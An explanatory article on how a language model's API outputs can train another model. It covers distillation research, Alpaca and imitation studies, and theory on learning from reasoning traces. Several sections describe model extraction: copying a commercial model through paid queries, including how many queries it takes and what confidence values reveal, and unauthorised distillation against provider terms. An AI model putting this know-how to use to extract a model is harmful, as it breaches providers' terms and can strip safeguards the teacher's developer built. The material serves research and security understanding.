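# Why a language model's outputs can be used to copy it: long answers, explanations and reasoning traces as training data

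## What an API returns and how another model learns from it

Distillation is training one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it on their own models, mostly to get a small, cheap model that does much of what a large one does. It also works on somebody else's model, because a company that sells access to a language model has to send its customers text, and language models learn from text. Security researchers treat distillation of somebody else's model as a case of model extraction, which means copying a model's behaviour or its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) through the access that ordinary users have.

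A customer's software normally reaches a commercial model through an API (application programming interface). The software sends a request, and the provider runs the model on its own machines and returns the output. The weights stay with the provider, so a student, meaning a model trained to imitate the commercial one, has only the output to learn from.

### One request and its response

OpenAI, in its developer guide to reasoning models, uses a small programming request as its running example. The customer wants a bash script, a short command-line program, that takes a matrix written as a line of text and prints its transpose, the same matrix with rows and columns swapped. Depending on the service and the settings, the response to such a request can have these parts:

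| Part | In the matrix example | Does the customer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The reply to the user, with the script in it | Yes |
| Code | The script itself | Yes |
| Explanation | Steps or reasons for the reader, such as why the script splits the text into rows first | Yes |
| Tool call | A structured instruction to the customer's software, for instance to run the script on a test matrix and report the result | Yes |
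| Reasoning summary | A short account of how the model went about the problem | On many services, sometimes only on request |
| Log-probabilities | For each token (a word or part of a word) of the answer, a number showing how likely the model thought it | On some services |
| Reasoning trace | The full working text that the model generated before answering | Usually not |

The reasoning trace can be by far the longest part of a model's output. OpenAI says it can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. OpenAI bills customers for these tokens at the output rate and reports their number, but does not return the text. Customers can opt in to receive a summary.

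Anthropic and Google have similar arrangements. In Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide to the Claude API, a response consists of separate blocks for thinking, text and tool use. The readable text in a thinking block is a summary written by a second model, and newer Claude models omit it unless the customer asks for it. The response also includes the full trace in encrypted form, which the customer's software sends back unread with the next request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. Google's *Gemini thinking* also describes an encrypted record, which is always present, and a summary, which may be empty.

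Providers hide the trace for commercial reasons and could technically return it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned its full trace, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how companies that host gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI has published, can pass the raw trace on to users. It adds that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this for now.

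A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software then selects one. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" 98% and spread the rest over thousands of alternatives. Log-probabilities record information that the answer's text leaves out: how strongly the model favoured the selected token and sometimes what the next most likely tokens were. OpenAI's sample response has a field for log-probabilities, but it is empty.

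### How the pair becomes a training example

A customer who stores a request with its answer already has a training example, an input paired with a worked output. Models usually learn from such examples through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training to predict the given answers token by token.

Training software cuts the request and the answer into tokens. The student reads the request and assigns probabilities to every possible first token of the answer. The software looks up the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. It then supplies that token, whatever the student would have preferred, and the student predicts the second one, and so on to the end. The score for the whole answer is the loss:

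L = −Σₜ log p_student(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the request and yₜ is the token at position t of the teacher's answer. The loss is the sum, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave to the teacher's token. With natural logarithms, a token the student gave a probability of 100% adds 0 to the loss, one it gave 50% adds 0.69, and one it gave 1% adds 4.6. Training changes the student's parameters in small steps that lower this total over many requests and answers. The student uses the request's tokens as context for its predictions, but they don't count towards the loss.

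This formula contains the tokens the teacher wrote but none of the teacher's parameters or probabilities. It would be the same if a human programmer had written the script. Any developer who can fine-tune a model on human-written answers can therefore use the same software to fine-tune it on a teacher's answers. The formula also works for any kind of text, because explanations, code, tool calls and reasoning summaries are all sequences of tokens. So are reasoning traces, where a student's developer can get them.

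### From probabilities to text

Distillation originally trained a student model on a teacher model's probabilities. Averaging the predictions of many networks gives better results than using a single network, but running all of them for every user takes a lot of computation. Rich Caruana and his collaborators showed that one small model could learn what such a collection had learned. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) later named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They trained the small model to match the large one's whole set of probabilities, which they called soft targets.

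Their example is a photograph of a BMW. A good classifier gives it a very small chance of being a garbage truck and a much smaller chance of being a carrot. That ranking reflects much of what the classifier has learned about how things resemble one another, and a label alone omits it. Because a confident model assigns almost no probability to wrong answers, Hinton and colleagues flattened the probabilities before training so the small ones would have some influence.

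On a standard test of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when it learned from labels alone, and a larger network made 67. The small network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the larger network's soft targets, which are the probabilities it gave to each possible digit. The researchers then removed every image of a 3 from the small network's training set, and it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had presumably learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the larger network gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. The 98.6% figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because it depends on a correction to the small network's bias against answering "3", and the researchers tuned that correction on the test set.

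An API that returns only text withholds soft targets, so for language models the more relevant precedent is Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. They worked on machine translation, where the output is a sentence and the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length. Nobody can match a teacher's probabilities over all of them. Kim and Rush replaced the whole distribution with a single sentence, the most probable translation that a search through the teacher's options could find. Their procedure has three steps:

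1. Train the teacher.
2. Have it translate the source sentences in the training set.
3. Train the student on those translations as if they were the human ones.

The third step is ordinary training with the loss given above.

For English-to-German translation, the teacher had 221 million parameters and the student 84 million. Kim and Rush scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human reference translation. The scores below come from greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word, and beam search, which tracks several candidate sentences at once.

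| What the student learned from | Greedy decoding | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations only | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Human translations plus the teacher's word-by-word probabilities | 15.4 | 17.7 |
| The teacher's translations | 18.9 | 19.0 |
| *The teacher itself* | *17.7* | *19.5* |

So the teacher's text helped this student much more than the teacher's probabilities did. Kim and Rush suggest that a small model cannot represent every acceptable translation, and does better if it uses its capacity for the ones the teacher is most likely to produce. On a smaller Thai to English task, the two kinds of training worked about equally well under beam search (13.6 for probabilities, 13.4 for text), and combining them worked better than either alone. These were also small networks built for a single task, so the size of the gains is weak evidence about present-day models. The procedure has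 lasted, though. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes distillation from a commercial language model as sending the teacher problems from some domain and fine-tuning the student on its responses.

### Copying through a paid API

Both of these research groups owned their teacher models. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied what an outsider who paid for predictions could do. Several cloud companies at the time let customers train a classifier and, in some cases, charge other people for each prediction. The services returned a label, such as "spam", and nearly all of them also returned a confidence value with many decimal places. The researchers built target models in their own accounts and tried to copy them using only queries.

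Logistic regression, the simplest target, shows why the confidence value mattered so much. The model multiplies each of its d input numbers by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. This conversion is reversible, so each confidence value reveals the exact total and gives a linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, the weights and the constant. An attacker can solve for all of them with d + 1 suitable queries. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average. A label without a confidence value reveals only which side of a dividing line an input falls on. With labels alone, the most efficient complete attack took about 2,050 queries, roughly 50 times as many. For classifiers with more than two classes and for small neural networks, the factor rose to as much as 100.

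Withholding the confidence values made copying more expensive but did not prevent it. Even with labels only, an average of 827 queries produced a copy of a two-class model that agreed with the original on more than 99% of tested inputs. With confidence values, copying a digit classifier on Amazon's service took only 650 queries, 70 seconds and seven cents. A language model's counterpart to these confidence values is its log-probabilities, which not every service returns.

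### Behaviour and weights

Logistic regression is also a special case because its equations had only one solution, so the copy had the same parameters as the original. Tramèr and colleagues had no such guarantee with a small neural network of 2,225 parameters. Their method searched for parameters that reproduced the observed outputs, and it might stop at a different set that also fitted them well. After 11,125 queries, the copy agreed with its target on 99.96% of test inputs, though its parameters may have been different.

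Fine-tuning on a language model's answers trains the student only to copy the teacher's behaviour. The student has its own parameters, often in a different number and arrangement, and training adjusts them to reproduce the teacher's text. They need not resemble the teacher's parameters. Hinton and colleagues thought people had been slow to see the potential of distillation because they equated a model's knowledge with its parameter values. The researchers proposed treating that knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a quite different model can also learn.

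A copy may reproduce only some of the original model's behaviour, and its maker may not mind the differences. Tramèr and colleagues measured agreement between the two models separately on inputs like the original's training data and on inputs drawn from the full range of possible inputs. They also pointed out that a copy may be right more often than the original while disagreeing with it a great deal. A developer who wants a student model that can program will probably not care whether its scripts match the teacher's line by line, as long as they run. The student's programming results are weak evidence of how it answers medical questions.

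### Permitted and unauthorised distillation

The mathematics of distillation is the same whoever owns the teacher. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers, counts distillation as authorised when it takes place within one company or under the permissive licence of an open model. Developers typically do this to make a model small enough to run on a phone, or a cheaper one for a narrow task. They can often train on the teacher's full probabilities and internal activations as well as its text.

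Unauthorised distillation is distillation against the provider's terms. The Forum calls it "adversarial distillation" and Google calls it a "distillation attack". The student's developer typically has only the outputs, so in practice they use supervised fine-tuning or something close to it. Google's cloud business sells distillation as a service, but its terms forbid distilling Gemini models without permission. The Google Threat Intelligence Group describes breaches as intellectual property theft and reports having disrupted several attempts. Google has an interest in that description, and a court might find that a customer broke a contract without agreeing that it was theft.

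The Frontier Model Forum also objects on safety grounds, because a student model may acquire a teacher's abilities without the safeguards that the teacher's developer built. The Forum concedes that every method of unauthorised distillation it lists also has innocent uses, which makes detection hard. For example, a request for a script that transposes a matrix looks the same whether the customer wants to run the script or train a model on it.

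## Why a long answer teaches more than a label

A student's loss on its teacher's answers comes partly from differences between the two models, which training can reduce, and partly from chance. The software that runs a language model usually picks each token with some randomness, so even a perfect copy of the teacher could not predict every token. If x is a request and the average runs over every answer y that the teacher might give, the loss splits exactly:

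average loss = H + D

H = −Σ p_teacher(y | x) log₂ p_teacher(y | x)

D = Σ p_teacher(y | x) log₂ [p_teacher(y | x) / p_student(y | x)]

H is the teacher's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its answers are. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the student from the teacher, which is zero only when both models give every answer the same probability. The split follows from writing log p_student as log p_teacher minus log(p_teacher / p_student). The student doesn't affect H, so training can lower only D. Base-2 logarithms give both quantities in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss.

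Suppose that at some point in an answer the teacher is equally likely to write "rows" or "lines", while the student gives "rows" a 90% chance and "lines" 10%. The student's average loss there is 1.74 bits, with 1 bit from the entropy of the teacher's choice and 0.74 from the student's divergence from the teacher. Training can bring the student to an even split. After that, the loss stays at 1 bit no matter how many more of the teacher's answers the developer buys.

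### Counting the bits

A teacher that returns one of ten labels, such as the digit in an image, supplies at most log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits of information per reply. It supplies that much only if all ten labels were equally likely beforehand.

Reinforcement learning often provides less information. The model generates its own attempts at a task, and the training software rewards the good ones. If the reward indicates only pass or fail and the model passes 1% of the time, a pass carries 6.6 bits because it is rare, but a failure carries only 0.014 bits because it was nearly certain. The average is about 0.08 bits per attempt.

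Suppose the student's loss on a 500-token answer averages 1.0 bit per token, of which 0.7 bits is the teacher's entropy. The remaining 0.3 bits per token add up to 150 bits over the whole answer, which means the teacher was typically 2¹⁵⁰ times as likely as the student to write that exact text.

| Training signal | Information | Number needed for 150 bits |
|---|---|---|
| One label out of ten | 3.3 bits at most | About 45 |
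| One pass/fail reward, 1% success rate | 0.08 bits on average | Nearly 1,900 |
| One 500-token answer | 150 bits of divergence | 1 |

The imbalance in the example is real, though the loss figures are illustrative. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that supervised training computes a loss on every token, whereas reinforcement learning yields a single number, often just success or failure, after an attempt that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The model also has to generate each attempt one token at a time, which takes much more computation than processing existing text. A developer who buys a teacher's answer avoids generating the attempts and gets a signal at every token.

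*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that a model can gain at most 16 bits of information from one token early in pre-training (the initial training on a very large body of text), and about 3 bits for most of pre-training. These figures estimate how unpredictable the next token is. No model could remove all of that unpredictability, so the figures are better read as upper limits than as amounts learned.

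The 150 bits are also an upper limit on what the student can learn from one answer. They measure the gap between the two models on that answer, and a single training step closes only a little of it. The bits from different answers can't simply be added together, because much of the gap on one answer is also present on the next. Ten thousand such answers therefore contain far less than 1.5 million bits of new information.

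### How much of it is ability

The loss formula gives every token the same weight, regardless of how useful it is to the reader. In the script that transposes a matrix, a teacher might open with a polite sentence, name its variables in a particular way and put a comment above each loop. Each of these choices adds to the divergence if the student would have chosen differently. Whether the script works may depend on a single index. If the student gave the correct index a probability of 10%, that token accounts for 3.3 of the 150 bits, as much as a ten-way label. Some of the other tokens set out useful steps, and many are style and format.

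A pass/fail reward carries very little information, but all of it concerns whether the attempt worked. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained several models on the same mathematics questions, either by distillation from a teacher's written solutions or by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning gave higher average accuracy across three mathematics tests for every model except a 7-billion-parameter one specialised in mathematics, which the researchers treat as an outlier. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone.

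This comparison used the same questions for both methods, but reinforcement learning generates many attempts at each question, so it doesn't measure what either method achieves with the same amount of computation. It does show that bits can't be treated as units of ability. If ability simply rose with the number of bits, the students with a loss on every token should have done much better than those trained with reinforcement learning.

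Javaheri and colleagues suggest a reason, which the formula for D shows. Each term is multiplied by the teacher's probability, so the loss is large wherever the student gives little probability to something the teacher often writes. The student can avoid that loss by spreading its probability over everything the teacher might write. This makes previously unlikely correct solutions more likely, but it can also make mistakes more likely. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, tends to concentrate probability on attempts that already succeed.

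### One sampled answer instead of the probabilities

D compares complete sets of probabilities, but a customer who buys text gets one sample from them. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the two kinds of training in almost the same way. With full probabilities, the loss at each position is

−Σₐ p_teacher(a) log p_student(a)

where a runs over the whole vocabulary. With text alone, the teacher's probabilities give way to a 1 for the token it wrote and a 0 for every other token. The 98% for "Paris" in the earlier example becomes 100%, and the other candidates disappear.

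Averaged over enough samples from the same context, the two losses agree. A token with a probability of 2% turns up about once in 50 samples, so a student could eventually learn its probability from how often it appears. But in long answers, the same context almost never comes up twice. At 0.7 bits of entropy per token, a 500-token answer has 350 bits, so one request has roughly 2³⁵⁰ plausible answers, and the student is trained on one of them. The text doesn't show which tokens were close to certain and which the software picked almost by chance, so training pushes the student towards both equally. The student can learn the difference only from patterns across many answers.

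This can increase the number of examples needed, according to the theory of behaviour cloning, which means learning a task by imitating records of an expert doing it. When a model is trained on a teacher's text, the teacher is the expert and the tokens are its actions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) derives how fast the performance gap between expert and imitator shrinks as the number of examples, n, grows. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n if the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, but it can shrink as slowly as 1/√n if the expert acts partly at random. At the slower rate, the imitator needs a hundred times as many examples, rather than ten times as many, to make the gap ten times smaller.

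Providers withhold useful information when they return text without probabilities, but the main effect is to slow the student's training. Kim and Rush's translation student avoided most of this slowdown because it trained on the most likely translation a search could find rather than a random sample.

### When the student writes alone

During training, the student model always continues text written by the teacher, but in use it continues its own. If it makes a mistake early in an answer, it must continue from text unlike any in its training data, which may make further mistakes more likely.

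Length could matter because a longer answer gives a student more chances to slip. If the student has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of departing from acceptable text at each token, it will get through a 500-token answer without a slip about 61% of the time, and a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time. An older analysis of behaviour cloning also assumes that a slip spoils everything after it. An answer of H tokens then has H places to slip, and each slip can spoil up to H tokens, so the expected damage grows with H².

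Foster and colleagues found that this pessimism depends on how one measures the imitator's errors. The older analysis starts from the average error per step, so it has to allow for a serious error at any step. Language models are trained to minimise the logarithmic loss summed over all the tokens of an answer, which is the same as finding the student that gives the teacher's complete answers the highest probability. The analysis can therefore track the probability that the student departs from the teacher anywhere in an answer.

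When the expert doesn't act at random, the proof then uses a symmetry. The student is as likely to depart from the teacher somewhere along one of the teacher's answers as the teacher is to depart from the student somewhere along one of the student's. So a student that does well on the teacher's text also does well on its own text, with no extra penalty for length. For a given number of answers, the once-in-a-thousand error rate in the arithmetic above therefore falls as the answers get longer, rather than staying fixed.

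For the result to hold, the student must use the same parameters at every position, as language models do, and the total score for an answer must stay within a fixed range however long the answer is. Most importantly, the student must be able to represent the teacher exactly.

The experiments mostly agreed with this. Foster and colleagues trained imitators on a simulated walking figure and on an Atari game, with episodes of 50 to 500 steps, and the gap between imitator and expert did not grow significantly with length. In the Atari game, longer episodes helped slightly, perhaps because each one contained more examples. They also trained small language models to imitate one that closed sequences of brackets in the correct order, and these imitators fell further behind as the sequences got longer. The researchers attribute this to longer bracket sequences needing a more complex model, and a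 measure of the expert network's complexity rose with length.

A student that is much smaller than its teacher probably breaks the main condition. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) give distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as an example of this in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They constructed problems in which a good student exists but training on next tokens does not find it. If the best available student has an error of ε², the trained one has an error of at least roughly ε² times the length of the answer. They also proved that changing the loss cannot avoid this in general if the loss still adds up errors token by token. A different method can avoid it in principle but needs an impractical amount of computation.

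These are worst cases, and they don't establish how much a typical language model is affected. They do suggest that a student's size affects how well it can use long answers. A student close to the teacher in capacity is less likely to go wrong partway through an answer, while a much weaker one may match the teacher token by token and still write poor answers of its own.

### Alpaca and the first cheap students

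*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) was the first widely noticed demonstration of how little the procedure could cost. The Stanford group started with Meta's LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that could continue text but had little training in following instructions. They gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 examples from a set of 175 instructions and answers written by people, and had it write 52,000 different instructions with answers for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA on these took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100.

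The group then compared Alpaca with its teacher, text-davinci-003, on requests that included email writing, social media and office tasks. The judges, the project's five student authors, were not shown which model wrote which answer. They preferred Alpaca in 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 in 89, but acknowledged that the test might be limited in scale and diversity.

Alpaca's answers were also usually shorter than ChatGPT's, like those of its teacher, text-davinci-003. It invented facts more often than its teacher, and it named Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital, although the capital has been Dodoma for decades. Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using text-davinci-003 to develop competing models. They took down the public demonstration because of hosting costs and flaws in its content filters.

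Other groups soon released similar student models, among them Vicuna, Koala and GPT4All. Vicuna's developers claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Many people in the industry concluded that companies selling access to closed models would soon have no advantage.

### Copying the style

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on ChatGPT's outputs, varying the amount of data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

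They built their broad collection from material people had already posted, without querying OpenAI's service. It held about 50,000 conversations that users shared on a website, about 27,000 ChatGPT responses from a research collection, and 10,000 examples from public chat servers. They also made a narrow collection of 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, in the style of Natural Questions, a standard test of facts found in Wikipedia.

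About 70 paid raters compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. That matched the enthusiasm about Alpaca. The researchers then ran standard tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, and on every one the students trained on the broad collection did no better than the models they had started from. More data of the same kind did not help. On Natural Questions, the scores were as follows:

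| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No ChatGPT outputs | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow collection of factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the narrow collection closed about a third of the gap for the smaller student and nearly two thirds for the larger one. The broad collection made both students worse.

To explain the raters' enthusiasm, Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the students' answers resembled ChatGPT's in form. They also compared two sets of ChatGPT's own answers to the same requests, which gave a rough upper limit on how similar a copy could be.

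| Measure of similarity | LLaMA | Student, 20 million tokens | Student, 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a list when ChatGPT's answer has one | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT's has one | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length with ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

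By these measures, the student trained on the largest data set matched ChatGPT's answers almost as closely as a second ChatGPT answer did. In one example, both models explained the difference between two machine-learning algorithms with an overview, a list and a closing summary. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct and the student's was entirely wrong, but raters without expert knowledge or much time would probably miss the difference. GPT-4, used as a judge, showed the same pattern of preferences. The students also copied ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text as their training data grew.

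The information count may explain why the copy learned style first. A habit such as ending with a summary recurs in thousands of answers, all of which provide evidence about the same few bits, while a particular fact may appear in one answer or in none. The narrow collection worked better because far more of its tokens concerned the kind of fact being tested.

Gudibande and colleagues go further and argue that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to bring out what it learned in pre-training. Their broad collection was roughly a thousand times smaller than a pre-training data set, and they thought it unreasonable to expect it to supply so much missing knowledge. Training on it might even do harm, since a student that trains on facts it has no other evidence for may learn to guess. Results improved steadily with the size of the base model, meaning the model as it stands after pre-training, and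 they advised developers of open models to build better base models.

Part of the drop on Natural Questions may have little to do with knowledge, because the test counts only exact matches with a short reference answer and students trained on conversations tend to write conversationally. The researchers attribute such declines to a mismatch between their chat data and the tests. The same effect could raise the scores of students trained on the narrow collection, which taught them to answer in a few words. The researchers also left programming requests out of the human ratings, used only simple ways of collecting data and used the teacher only to supply answers for supervised fine-tuning.

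### What later work changed

The importance of the student's own capacity has held up. Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the results. In words, it reads:

student's loss = teacher's loss + (difficulty of imitating the teacher) × (a term that shrinks with the student's size and training data)

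All the losses here are on ordinary web text. The formula predicted these losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used to fit it. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss. Better teachers were also harder to imitate, so the difficulty factor grows as the teacher's loss falls. Past some point, the added difficulty outweighs the benefit of a better teacher and the student gets worse, an effect known as the capacity gap.

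These students trained on the teacher's full probabilities, which a customer of a commercial service rarely gets, so the formula can't predict what a given number of purchased answers would achieve. It also predicts loss on web text, which doesn't directly measure factual recall or programming ability. Its economic conclusions probably still hold qualitatively. With enough data or computation, a student trained directly on human text always caught up with a distilled one. Distillation was more efficient only up to a limit that rose with the student's size, and only if the teacher already existed or had other uses. A company that distils a competitor's model meets that last condition because the competitor has already paid to train the teacher.

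Gudibande and colleagues doubted whether anyone could collect a broad imitation data set on the scale of pre-training, or whether doing so would be worthwhile. Large developers now routinely make models by distillation at that scale. Busbridge and colleagues list Google's Gemma and Gemini families and Apple's own models among those that distillation improved. Broad transfer is therefore possible when the teacher's owner supplies full probabilities and enormous amounts of data. An outsider who buys answers has neither, so the 2023 result about small, general collections still applies.

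The evidence is less favorable to the claim that fine-tuning only brings out existing knowledge. Javaheri and colleagues also measured how often a model solves a mathematics problem at least once in many attempts, a rough indication of which problems it can solve at all. Reinforcement learning improved first-attempt accuracy more, but training on the teacher's solutions did more to improve this second measure. The teacher's text enabled the student to produce solutions that it would otherwise have produced extremely rarely or never.

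Gudibande and colleagues varied the amount of data, its subject matter and the base model, but not how much of its working the teacher model showed in each answer. Within weeks, Microsoft researchers replied with Orca, a student model trained on answers with much fuller explanations.

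## Explanations as training data

Orca's developers argued that earlier student models had learned little beyond style partly because their teachers' answers were shallow. An explanation can help a student because it replaces one hard mapping, from question to answer, with several easier ones, each from the question and the steps so far to the next step. The difference can be large, as it is for a problem called parity.

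### Finding ten hidden bits

In one example, a teacher is given strings of 20 random bits, each a 0 or a 1. It answers whether the same ten positions in every string hold an odd number of ones. The student sees the strings and answers and has to work out which ten positions the teacher uses.

There are 184,756 ways to choose ten positions out of 20. A student that tries them one at a time can't start from a poor guess and gradually improve it, because a guess with nine of the ten positions right gives the correct answer for exactly half of all strings, the same as a guess with none right.

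Now suppose the teacher adds up its ten bits one at a time, always in the same order, and after each one writes 1 if the running total is odd and 0 if it is even. If the first three hidden positions hold 1, 1 and 0, it writes 1, 0, 0. The written digit changes only when the new bit is a 1, so each pair of neighbouring digits reveals one hidden bit. The student looks for the position whose bit matches the first digit in every example, which takes at most 20 checks. The second position takes at most 19, and so on down to 11 for the tenth, or 155 in all. With 50 hidden positions out of 100, there are about 10²⁹ possible sets, but a student that sees the running totals needs at most 3,775 checks.

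The running totals reduce the number of examples needed by only about half, but they reduce the number of candidates to check by a factor of more than a thousand. Each labelled string rules out about half of the wrong sets, so after 20 strings an average of 0.18 wrong sets remain. In principle, then, about 20 bare answers are usually enough to identify the hidden positions. With running totals, about ten strings are enough.

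Gaussian elimination, the standard way of solving linear equations, solves parity faster than trying every set, as Kim and Suzuki (2024) point out in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*. For strings of d bits, it needs a number of examples proportional to d and a number of operations proportional to d³. Neural network training instead averages over many examples to decide how to change each parameter, and for parity this average is almost the same whichever positions are hidden. Elimination also fails when some of the answers are wrong. The best known algorithm for that case takes time that grows almost exponentially with d, according to Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*.

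Neural networks run into this difficulty in practice. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) trained a network the size of BERT-base, a 2018 language model, to find the parity of half the bits in a string without telling it which half. The intermediate results they supplied were the parities of pairs of those bits, then of pairs of pairs, and so on. On 32-bit strings, the network learned nothing from answers alone in more than two million training steps, but learned the task easily when also trained on these partial parities.

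Wies and colleagues also proved that, without the steps, the number of parameter updates needed grows exponentially with the length of the string, but only polynomially with the steps included. The exponential result applies to training that uses the whole data set for every update. The more common method, which uses a small random batch each time, can learn parity from an unusual starting point. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) reports that the steps exponentially reduce the number of examples needed by transformers, the type of network behind current language models, but it assumes that each step depends on exactly one earlier token.

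### What the theory proves

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) extends the question to any task that a model solves by writing T tokens, the last of which is the answer. It assumes that the teacher is deterministic, makes no errors and applies the same rule at every token. It also assumes that every output has the same length and that the student could represent the teacher exactly. For language models, all of these assumptions are idealisations except that the same rule applies at every token.

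The bounds depend on how flexible the student's possible rules are. If tokens are 0 or 1, the standard measure is the VC dimension, V, which is the largest number of texts for which those rules can produce every possible pattern of next tokens. Suppose the student should get at most a fraction ε of final answers wrong, with probability at least 1 − δ. Up to a constant factor, these numbers of examples are enough:

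| What the student sees | Sufficient number of examples |
|---|---|
| Answers only | [V · T · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)] / ε |
| Answers and steps | [V · log T · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)] / ε |

The proof counts the different ways the student's possible rules can behave on the training data. On N texts, rules of VC dimension V can behave in at most roughly Nⱽ different ways, and the number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of that count. With the steps visible, m examples contain mT texts for which the student must predict the next token, so the logarithm is V log(mT). With answers alone, the intermediate tokens are missing, and each question has up to 2ᵀ possible continuations. The count becomes (m · 2ᵀ)ⱽ, and its logarithm is V(log m + T log 2), which grows linearly with T.

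Joshi, Vardi and colleagues also constructed tasks that need a number of examples proportional to T when the student sees only answers, but not every task does. For rules that output 1 when a weighted sum of recent tokens is high enough, they could not tell whether seeing the steps reduces the number of examples needed. As with parity, the steps do provably reduce the computation. A student that sees them can find a suitable rule in polynomial time using a standard method called linear programming. No polynomial-time algorithm can learn the task from answers alone if, for example, RSA encryption is hard to invert.

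*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) later proved that when the examples include the steps, the number needed doesn't have to grow with the length T at all. With answers alone, the number can stay constant, grow in proportion to T, or grow at nearly any rate in between, depending on the task. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) then reached the best possible rate for binary tokens, (V + log(1/δ))/ε up to a constant. Under these assumptions, learning to write a long explanation takes no more examples than learning to write one token. The method trains several students on random resamplings of the examples and lets them vote on each token.

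These bounds are the same for every explanation, however informative its steps are. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measured how much the content helps. They treat every rule that the student might adopt as a rival to the teacher's, and call a rival bad if it gets more than a fraction ε of the answers wrong. The measure is based on how often a bad rival can pass for the teacher:

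I(ε) = minimum, over all bad rivals, of −log P(rival gives the teacher's answer and the teacher's steps)

A bad rival matches the teacher on one random example with probability at most e^(−I(ε)), and on m examples with probability at most e^(−m·I(ε)). If there are N possible rules, the student can rule out all the bad ones, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

m = [log N + log(1/δ)] / I(ε)

examples. With answers alone, ε replaces I(ε) in this formula. Suppose every rival that gets more than 1% of the answers wrong also departs from the teacher's steps on at least half of all questions. Then I(ε) is at least 0.69 instead of 0.01, and one explained answer is worth about 69 bare ones.

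Steps unrelated to the answer add nothing to I(ε), while an explanation that stated the entire rule would make one example sufficient. For parity, I(ε) is the same with and without the teacher's running totals, because a rival with only the last position wrong matches all the totals half the time, as often as it matches the bare answer. This is a limitation of I(ε), which reflects only the number of examples needed and does not include the work of searching through the candidates.

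If the student can represent the teacher, including reasoning steps in the training data never increases the number of examples needed. If it can't, the steps can do harm. Altabaa and colleagues describe a student that could match all of the teacher's answers but none of its steps. Training that student on both answers and steps guarantees nothing, and the developer would do better to delete the steps. A small student with a much stronger teacher may have a milder version of this problem.

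### Early students trained on explanations

The experiments on language models came before most of this theory. In 2022, prompting a model to reason step by step worked mainly in models with more than 100 billion parameters. Researchers had trained smaller models on reasoning steps written by people, but good steps were expensive. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, used a very large model to write the steps, then fine-tuned models of 0.3 to 6.7 billion parameters on them. They reported notable reasoning ability in the smaller models.

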